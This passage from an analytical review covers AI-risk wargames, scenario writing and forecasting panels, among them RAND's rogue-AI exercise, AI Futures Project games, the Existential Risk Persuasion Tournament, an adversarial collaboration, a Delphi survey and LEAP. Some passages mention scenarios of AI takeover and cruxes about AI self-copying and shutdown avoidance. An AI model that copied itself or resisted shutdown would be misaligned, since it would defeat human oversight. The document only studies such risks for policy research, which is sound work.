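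In every run, participants first argued about who was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for war and deter a move on Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined the second week's response.

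Participants then looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Scenario workshops look for the same kind of robust options, but these participants found them under pressure, after noticing that their first choices conflicted.

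In the second turn, participants in all four runs wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance, and backup systems for essential services. In one run, someone pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks that everyone was planning to use. In two runs, participants couldn't agree on whether to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines, because some feared that people would also destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

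Based on these discussions, Smith and colleagues mainly recommended developing the ability to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly (probably with help from AI companies), making critical infrastructure more resilient, and writing a detailed response plan before a crisis. RAND's analysts drew up the lists from notes and included capabilities that participants had only implied, so the lists partly reflect the analysts' judgement.

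The participants were also less senior than the roles they played. Of the 50 people in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth run consisted entirely of officials, while the third had one official and 11 analysts, most of them junior. Comparing these two runs could have shown whether experienced officials notice problems that analysts miss, but Smith and colleagues often report how many runs produced an idea without saying which runs.

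The finding that identifying the attacker is important was partly predictable, since the designers had hidden the attacker's identity. The conflict between responses is more informative because it follows from real relations between the United States and China. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the scenario and give participants some of the capabilities earlier groups asked for. If groups that can identify the attacker quickly still can't stop the AI, the government may do better to spend its money on backups.

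### Writing a future in which the policy works

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, recommends a less demanding test that one person can do. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) proposes that a policy's supporters write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, they ask what happens next and whether every government and company is acting in its own interests.

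Vague proposals tend to fail these tests immediately. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development" of advanced AI may be unable to say which countries would vote on what. Plans to win a race against China often leave out what the winner would do in the year before China catches up. Someone who proposes retraining programmes, which worked after earlier waves of automation, has to explain where the retrained workers would go if AI could do all office work, and how long it would take for AI to do those jobs too.

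The group caught a mistake in its own plan this way. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best programmers, but then realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist yet. So they revised an earlier part of the story to include an urgent programme to develop it, and moved this work up their list of real policy priorities. A panel could easily have approved the pause without noticing the problem.

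The finished story, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. The story's detail made it easier for others to disagree usefully. One alternative raised in discussion was to heavily restrict the supply of computing power and let research on algorithms continue at the resulting slower pace. Its proponent thought this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years.

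Writing such a story has drawbacks, most of which the AI Futures Project admits. Readers can't tell which details are essential and which are decoration. Busy officials may not read it. Its writers may become too confident in a future they have imagined vividly. The group therefore advises checking a policy against other stories too. It says that passing the test is a minimum requirement, like submitting a blueprint when bidding for a building contract.

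A writer also controls every character and can easily make an opponent cooperate. The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise helps by giving each role to a different player, who follows that role's interests. Players represent governments, AI companies and safety researchers, and one person plays the AI systems, whose goals may be harmful, friendly or a mixture. A reader of the group's post objected that real leaders often act out of pride or on a whim. The group accepts that people don't always follow their interests, but thinks writers should say so openly when a story depends on it.

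Two of these games show how much the starting assumptions matter. In one, a capable and very worried American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, the worried government was China's, and the AI systems won easily. China had little to offer the United States, which had far more computing power, and couldn't even persuade Brazil to support its proposal.

These games don't establish that only the United States can lead a pause. Each version was played only once, and the second started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to negotiate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thought that China could also have played more boldly. Anyone drafting a treaty can still use the result to consider what a weaker country could offer a stronger one that doesn't share its fears. A good next test would start earlier and have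 a different person play China.

### Why 43 games don't give a probability

Statistics from repeated games describe only similar players under the same rules. Suppose the facilitators of Intelligence Rising offered a delay in 40 of their games and every team refused. If teams accept with probability p, the chance of 40 refusals in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls below 5 percent when p is above about 7 percent. This does not show that the leading developer has at most a 7 percent chance of delaying a dangerous system. Another 400 games would make the figure more precise but no more relevant to a real company, whose directors could go to prison or lose their own families.

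Who plays also affects the results. Most players of Intelligence Rising came from Europe and North America, and they usually portrayed China as careful about AI safety. That portrayal may be accurate, but it is evidence of what Western players think about China. Bloomfield had the same objection to political games in the 1950s. The best remedy is to recruit people who have worked in or studied the Chinese government and ask them in the debriefing which moves they found implausible.

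Practitioners mostly reply that they aren't trying to produce probabilities. Smith and colleagues recommend games for problems where nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they are related. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed theirs mainly for teaching, list its biases at length and invite other teams to build rival games. They also point out that at least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge, which makes the players' moves more realistic. This is a good defence of games as a source of ideas, because a player who finds a loophole has shown that it exists, even if the rest of the game was unrealistic.

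Keeping likelihood out of the conclusions is harder. The Government Office for Science says that estimating the likelihood of its scenarios is outside its report's scope. Yet the report's key findings include an expectation that a few companies will continue to dominate frontier AI towards 2030, the opposite of what happens in the Open Frontier scenario. An official could reasonably take this as a hint to ignore that scenario. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments should prepare for superintelligence even if it has only a 5 percent chance of arriving within five years. They may well be right, but a minister choosing between this and preparing for a pandemic needs to know whether the chance is nearer to 5 percent or 0.05 percent, and a scenario can't provide that estimate. It has to come from a separate forecast, preferably one that people make before they spend a day working through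 the scenario.

Designers' assumptions do less harm when there are several designers. For the ban on large training runs, a sponsor could commission two short games from teams that disagree about how dangerous AI is, and run each with three or four different groups. The notetakers should record whether each option came from the players or from the briefing, since the sponsor learns nothing new from an idea the designers supplied. If players in both games get round the inspections in the same way, the drafters should fix that part of the treaty first.

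## Whether mixed groups come to agree

A mixed team may not reach the single agreed forecast that sponsors often hope for. When specialists and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about AI catastrophe, most of the gap between their forecasts remained. On a different question, how much AI will change society, similar groups moved closer together over nine months without any debate.

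### Four months of trying to persuade

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, said teams would write explanations meant to change other people's minds.

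Participants forecast in four stages. They first worked alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged these into mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's forecasts and reasons before its members made their final revisions.

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for questions about years after 2030, as Rose Hadshar explains in a summary co-written with the institute. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. More accurate predictions of those answers earned a higher score. The organisers also gave prizes for good written reasons.

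Reciprocal scoring encourages people to understand the other side, but someone could predict the experts' median perfectly without ever moving their own forecast towards it. It also rewards familiarity with the group being predicted. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which may be just because they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

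These were the medians when the tournament closed, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Human extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

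Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. The tournament's first report, *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), similarly describes "minimal convergence of beliefs".

Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only a little of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The comparison is rough because the later question didn't specify a cause of extinction.

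Some readers and participants thought the tournament wasn't a fair test of persuasion. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction. One participant said that team discussion had faded over the months, and another hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

### Eight weeks between two camps

Rosenberg and colleagues designed their adversarial collaboration partly to test these objections. It ran in April and May 2023, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published the results in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. For the concerned group, the researchers chose 11 people they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe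 above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the 11.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Participants also debated on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative.

The sceptics read a series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, and most attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk, but the concerned group had no equivalent course in scepticism. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. If exposure to the other side's arguments were enough to change minds, the sceptics should have changed their views a lot.

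The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose only slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Five sceptics raised their estimates for substantive reasons and four lowered them. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, with six people lowering their estimates and nobody raising theirs.

Even the concerned group changed its estimates largely for reasons other than the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had lowered their estimates because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. One of them went from 60 to 30 percent. Of the other three, one had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now considered an AI takeover without a catastrophe more likely, and one gave no reason. In a group of 11, the median is one person's estimate, and one of the people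 who cited the political response had moved from exactly 25 percent to exactly 20. The fall in the median may therefore be mostly a reaction to the news.

### How much the gap narrowed

In percentage points, the gap between the two medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9, or by about 20 percent. Another way to measure it is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, moving from 0.1 to 1 percent is about as large a change as moving from 1 to 9 percent. The gap between the two medians was

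before: ln(0.25/0.75) − ln(0.001/0.999) = −1.10 + 6.91 = 5.81

after: ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.0012/0.9988) = −1.39 + 6.72 = 5.34

which is a reduction of only 8 percent. Using the groups' means instead of their medians gives two more answers.

| How the gap is measured | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians, percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Medians, log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | 8% |
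| Means, percentage points | 27.9 | 23.3 | 16% |
| Means, log-odds | 4.29 | 4.21 | 2% |

The last figure is so small because the sceptics' mean moved away from the other group, from 0.54 to 0.46 percent.

The choice of scale also affects how much each group seems to have moved toward the other. The change in the concerned group's median accounts for nearly all of the narrowing in percentage points, but in log-odds the sceptics' move from 0.10 to 0.12 percent accounts for 39 percent of it. The scale can also reverse a conclusion. In the tournament, the two groups were further apart about extinction by 2100 than by 2030 in percentage points, but much closer in ratios.

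Log-odds are better for judging how people respond to evidence, because evidence multiplies a person's odds. Percentage points are better for decisions that depend on expected losses, since a fall from 25 to 20 percent matters far more to an insurer than a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. As with the rule for combining estimates, organisers should choose the scale before seeing the results. Reporting how many people moved in each direction and why also helps, and in this case is more informative than any of the four percentages.

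### What the two camps disagreed about

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap. One was that the two sides hadn't engaged with or understood each other's arguments, but the evidence is mostly against this. At the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and its summary of the other side's arguments largely matched what that side had written. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group.

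However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project noticed that the sceptics' summary left out one argument. The sceptics' main point was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. The missing argument, which came first on the concerned group's list, was that many things would also have to go right for humanity to survive. The omission may not mean much, since Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one participant making this argument, but the argument directly answers the sceptics' strongest point.

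Another possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and researchers suggested about 250 cruxes, and participants gave quick forecasts on 33 of them. Resolving even one of the best, the question about self-copying and shutdown avoidance, would be expected to narrow the gap for the median pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. AI's economic effects, which people often argue about, were not a strong crux for either side.

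Part of the reason is mathematical. A sceptic who puts catastrophe at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later raising that estimate to 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of reaching 1 percent already accounts for the whole 0.1 percent. The institute suggests that when people disagree this strongly, no single question is likely to narrow the gap much. But a question could do so if the two sides agreed on what each answer would mean and disagreed about which answer was coming. Suppose both would put catastrophe at 27 percent after a "yes" and at zero after a "no". Someone at 25 percent must then think "yes" is about 93 percent likely, and someone at 0.1 percent must think it is about 0.4 percent likely. None of the questions about 2030 came close to dividing the two sides this way.

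Expectations about the longer term divided them more. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned group. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

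The thousand-year question also covered milder outcomes, such as people becoming very unhappy, so the longer period may not be the only reason for the agreement. But the groups still disagreed when the outcome was less severe than in the original question and the deadline was the same. Their median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity by 2100 were 32 percent and 1 percent. This suggests that the longer period explains more of the agreement than the milder outcomes do, and that much of the dispute is about how fast things will happen.

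The last explanation was that the groups see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and concerned participants from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. A better forecasting question probably can't resolve differences of this kind.

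### Where 272 experts agreed

The Delphi method doesn't require experts to persuade each other. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* to ask 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79 percent) completed all of them.

The researchers recruited people through a database of authors and conference speakers and attendees, nominations from participants, a public form and their own professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited through the database and nominations, 163 completed the survey. Except when naming their top concerns, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163. This approach draws on relevant knowledge, but people who specialise in a risk may also be unusually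 worried about it, as Saeri's team acknowledges.

Experts rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it on a scale from 1 to 5. The main paper defines consensus as at least 90 percent of ratings within one point of the median and more than 60 percent exactly on it. The supplement gives the second threshold as 50 percent, and the notes to the figures mention only the 90 percent condition. An item with 55 percent of its ratings on the median could therefore pass or fail depending on which version the analysts used.

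The experts often agreed that AI users and the wider public were the most vulnerable, and that companies providing computing power and data were among the least vulnerable. They also agreed that the developers of general-purpose AI had a high or primary responsibility for dealing with most risks, and they rated the responsibility of governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly high.

They agreed much less in the middle of the scale. When the median rating for an actor was "extremely vulnerable", 81 percent of the results met the consensus rule, compared with 14 percent when it was "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues take this to mean that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. That may be partly true, but the scale also makes consensus easier to reach at its ends. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If the curve is centred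 on 3, about 87 percent of ratings fall within one point of the median and 38 percent fall on it, so the item fails the rule. If the curve is centred on 5.5, everyone who would have rated above 5 has to choose 5. Then 98 percent of ratings fall within one point of the median and 84 percent fall on it, so the item passes, even though opinions vary as much as before.

Each expert estimated how severe the harm would be by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The researchers reported the averages and didn't apply a consensus rule. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no extra measures. "Catastrophic" included more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri's team says the experts disagreed sharply about such extreme outcomes, which the average doesn't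 show.

The experts also had quite different priorities. Each could choose up to three top concerns from the full list, and only 26.8 percent chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks. If every expert had picked three at random, about 12.5 percent would have chosen each risk.

Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreements about vulnerability, which better evidence could resolve, from disagreements about responsibility, which often depend on values. Whether a cloud provider should be held responsible for harm done by a customer's AI is largely a question of values, so another Delphi round is unlikely to settle it.

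The study is weaker evidence about whether opinions moved, because the main paper reports the panel's ratings but not how much they changed from round to round. Experts saw the spread of answers and the written reasons before each new round. The form was already filled in with their previous ratings, which saved time but made keeping an old answer the easiest choice. The researchers have published their data, so others may be able to check how many people revised their answers. They may also be able to check whether the 58 who dropped out had disagreed with the rest, since a panel can seem to converge when dissenters leave.

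### Moving closer without a debate

LEAP, the institute's monthly survey, can track how opinions change without discussion. In its first wave, in summer 2025, panellists forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They gave a probability for each level of the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 on this scale, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Analysts can calculate an expected level from the panellists' probabilities.

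LEAP repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who had taken part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters more than halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Proportionally, it narrowed much more than in the adversarial collaboration, and without the moderated calls. Meanwhile, the gap between experts and the public widened from 0.68 to 0.81.

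The most likely reason for the rise is that AI kept improving. When the second survey opened, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success took human experts about an hour and a half. Before it closed, METR reported just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert in the survey expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. People who follow AI closely would have seen many such results over nine months. Members of the public probably saw fewer, which may be why their forecasts changed less.

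Panellists could also have influenced one another indirectly. The institute published the first results in 2025, so superforecasters could have seen that experts expected larger effects. To separate the influence of news from that of other people's opinions, an organiser could withhold the group's answers from half the panel until the next wave.

Comparing the same people in both waves means that a change in membership can't explain a rise in the average. The result could still be biased, because people who are still answering surveys after nine months may follow AI more closely than those who quit, and so may be more likely to raise their estimates. Comparing the first answers of people who stayed and people who left would give some idea of how different the two groups were.

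We can be fairly confident that both groups now expect AI to matter more, but less confident that they are coming together, because chance could more easily explain the narrowing than the rise. About 26 percent of participants moved by more than one point, some up and some down. If changes follow a bell curve, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.9. Assume, for illustration, that 50 of the 264 participants were superforecasters. Each group's rise would then be about three times its standard error, which is unlikely to be luck. But the superforecasters rose by only 0.19 more than the experts, and the standard error of that difference would be about 0.14. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large roughly one time in six.

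The question was also about how much AI will change society, not how dangerous it will be. Experts and superforecasters on LEAP now have similar expectations about when AGI will arrive, with medians of 2050 and 2047 respectively if it arrives this century. But in the adversarial collaboration, the two camps' estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold even though they also agreed about powerful AI.

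### Why disagreement lasts

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's proof that rational people who start with identical beliefs, or "priors", must reach the same probability if their estimates and their rationality are common knowledge. It also notes that identical priors are a doubtful assumption.

People with different priors may not come to agree even if they communicate perfectly. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1 percent and a concerned person at 25 percent see the same evidence and agree that it multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. The sceptic moves to 1 percent and the concerned person to 77 percent. Both responded to the evidence in the same way, yet the gap between them has tripled in percentage points, though it hasn't changed in log-odds. The opposing starting points in the 2023 project, slow historical change and the fate of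 less intelligent species, look a lot like different priors. People can still argue about which comparison is more relevant to AI, so a difference in priors doesn't have to end the discussion.

Distrust of long arguments can also produce large gaps. Joe Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk, which Hadshar compares with the tournament's forecasts, begins with four steps. He gave a 65 percent chance that by 2070 people would be able to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically, 80 percent that they would have strong incentives to build them, 40 percent that systems that don't seek power would be much harder to build, and 65 percent that some systems would then seek power in ways that cause great damage. Each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened.

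0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.135, or about 14 percent

Someone whose estimate for every step is 20 percentage points lower gets 2.4 percent overall. Two people who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore reach final answers almost sixfold apart. Sceptics are right that each extra step lowers the product, but the method leaves out other routes to the same disaster, and its answer is too low if people forget that one step can make the next more likely.

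Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's post disagreed about how to interpret the concerned group's trust in long arguments. One wondered whether its members trusted such arguments in general or only about AI. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who expects things to continue as before. That seems to explain why the arguments are long without giving a reason to believe them.

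Social and personal interests may also keep people from changing their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that events will soon prove them embarrassingly wrong. They found that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long term. This fits their explanation, but someone who sincerely expects slow progress followed by disaster would also make extreme forecasts only for the long term.

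In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. This could reflect conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants trusted their peers to change their minds only for good reasons. Nobody has measured which group feels more pressure to conform. One reader argued that people working on AI safety have more at stake, because their work would be enormously important if they are right, but superforecasters also have a reputation and a social circle.

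Selection probably explains part of the 2023 result. The researchers chose people with strong and opposing views, many of whom had already heard the other side's arguments and rejected them. Even so, the two groups' estimates nearly met, as the highest initial estimate among the sceptics was 3 percent and the lowest in the concerned group was 4 percent. An ordinary panel would include more people with views in between, who might be easier to persuade. Selection is a weaker explanation for the tournament result, because the organisers didn't divide people by their views on AI.

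Participants in adversarial collaborations in other fields don't usually adopt the opposing view either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34 percent reported some change of belief, 24 percent reported none and 41 percent said it was complicated. Many came away with a more detailed theory instead of a different one. Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration may resolve disagreements that their Delphi study could not, but judging by this survey, it is more likely to identify the source of a disagreement than to resolve it.

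Different starting assumptions and different trust in theoretical arguments seem to be the best-supported explanations for the disagreement, because both appeared repeatedly in participants' own reasons. Neither explanation implies that one side is irrational. Early results don't favor either group, since both were about equally accurate on the tournament's first 38 questions to resolve, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

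### Using a panel that disagrees

People can agree on what to do without agreeing on a probability. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and, separately, the time of 100 new researchers among different threats to humanity. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share of each, although their estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold. The two groups differed slightly on a third question, about dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these threats. At the end of the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

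A sponsor can use simple arithmetic to see which disagreements matter. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and an inspection programme would reduce its probability by a tenth. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12 percent should value the programme at $1.2 billion, and someone who puts it at 20 percent should value it at $200 billion. If the programme costs $1 billion, both should support it, and they don't need to settle their disagreement. If it costs $50 billion, only the second should support it, so the decision depends on whose estimate is closer to the truth. Decision-makers can't see this if a report gives only a combined probability.

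The 2023 project also produced a practical agreement of this kind, although its members' views ended almost as far apart as they began. Results from tests for self-copying and shutdown avoidance would matter to both camps, so both have a reason to want the tests done well.

Agreement can be a poor guide to the truth. RAND's automation panel narrowed its IQ-test forecast and was still wrong. Two groups that reach the same number separately provide better evidence than two that reach it through discussion, but only if they rely on separate information. LEAP's experts and superforecasters follow much of the same news, so an exaggerated result could raise both groups' forecasts. To test how much a panel's agreement is worth, an organiser can give the same question to a second panel, recruited through different contacts, before publishing the first panel's answer. If the second panel agrees just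 as firmly on a different number, the sponsor should not trust either number very much.

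## Whether the forecasts are accurate and the proposals useful

Sponsors usually wait years to learn whether a panel's forecasts were right, though they can see immediately whether its members agree. The best evidence so far on the accuracy of panels like these comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, because 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. There is much less evidence on whether panels' proposals are useful.

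### The tournament's first results

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

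The two groups made different mistakes, however. The table gives the probability that each had assigned to what AI actually achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
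| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields. Their better record on AI may therefore come from knowing more about AI, or from a habit of expecting technology to advance quickly, which happened to prove right for AI.

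The four AI results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because much the same improvement in language models probably lies behind all of them. Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives about 0.002 for the experts and 0.00003 for the superforecasters, a ratio of 65. If the results were independent, someone who began with no preference between the two groups' views of AI should now be 98 percent confident in the experts' view. If the results amount to a single test, the typical ratio for one question, about 2.8, is a better guide, and it justifies only 74 percent confidence.

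Taking the median of everyone's forecasts required very little work and produced a large gain in accuracy of about one standard deviation, roughly the step from the 50th to the 84th percentile. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and one extending the current trend. The combined forecasts may have slightly outperformed the first rule, but they did not beat the second. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits such rules. Even so, a panel's report should print the trend line beside the panel's figure and explain any difference, because the panel has added only that difference.

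Many people hoped the results would show which side to believe about catastrophe. They don't. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. Luck in the scores would hide a weak link, because

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of score differences due to lasting skill)

If that share is 40 percent, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.19, which a study of 169 people would probably detect, but one of 0.15 would appear as 0.09, which it could easily miss. A strong link is therefore unlikely, and a weak one would hardly help a minister choose between estimates of 0.4 and 3 percent. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments suit this subject poorly, because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes for long-run outcomes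 are hard to find.

The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and experts a 9 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

### AI forecasts since then

A more recent result also suggests that forecasters expect AI to improve too slowly. LEAP's spring 2026 survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The public's median forecast was 3 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that before the survey closed, METR had published a measurement of just over three hours. That already exceeded the public's forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

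The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have published accuracy scores for LEAP yet. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes identifying the most accurate panellists as something still to come. Until those scores exist, it seems reasonable to assume that panels somewhat underestimate how fast AI capabilities will advance. That assumption doesn't automatically extend to forecasts about jobs or disasters, because faster progress on benchmarks is weak evidence about how quickly hospitals adopt AI or how often criminals misuse it.

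### What teamwork added in the Good Judgment Project

The tournament had no comparison group of people who worked alone throughout, so it can't show how much teamwork helped. Experiments from the Good Judgment Project can show this. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on those experiments, which used 199 geopolitical questions over two years. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to work alone, to work alone while seeing the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join an online team of up to 25. Some also received about 45 minutes of training in probability.

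Team members were the most accurate, followed by people who could see others' forecasts. The next table compares team members with people who worked entirely alone. Mellers and colleagues used the doubled version of the Brier score, so the worst possible score is 2.

| | Alone, question's first week | Team, first week | Alone, last week | Team, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no training | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
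| Year 1, probability training | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Year 2, no training | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, probability training | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

In the last week before a question closed, team members' error scores were 29 to 38 percent lower (better) than those of people working alone. In the first week, they were only 5 to 17 percent lower. Teams shared news articles, and more useful news is available when an event is close. The first-week figures are probably the better guide for a forecast about AI in 2040, though even they come from questions that stayed open for about three months on average.

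The teams also had the advantage of training in how to criticise one another's forecasts constructively. This doesn't cast doubt on the result, but the experiment tested coached teams, and a group of strangers without that training probably wouldn't do as well.

The table also scores individuals, whereas a sponsor usually wants one combined forecast. People who share their reasons may become both more accurate and more alike. Suppose people working alone have an average squared error of 0.20 and a diversity of 0.08, while team members have 0.16 and 0.03. The team members are individually more accurate, but their average forecast has a squared error of 0.13 (0.16 − 0.03), compared with 0.12 (0.20 − 0.08) for the people working alone. The individual scores therefore don't show whether teamwork improves the combined forecast.

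Mellers and colleagues put the 60 best forecasters from the first year into five elite teams for the second. These superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last, and they made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The researchers compare the effect of bringing them together to a steroid injection. But they didn't have any of the top performers work alone, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from working with other top performers.

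Good procedure didn't help forecasters anticipate a real surprise. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at around 20 percent and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. Then a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question and untrained people working alone scored 1.31, where lower is better. Steady forecasts of 15 and 19 percent would have produced about the same scores.

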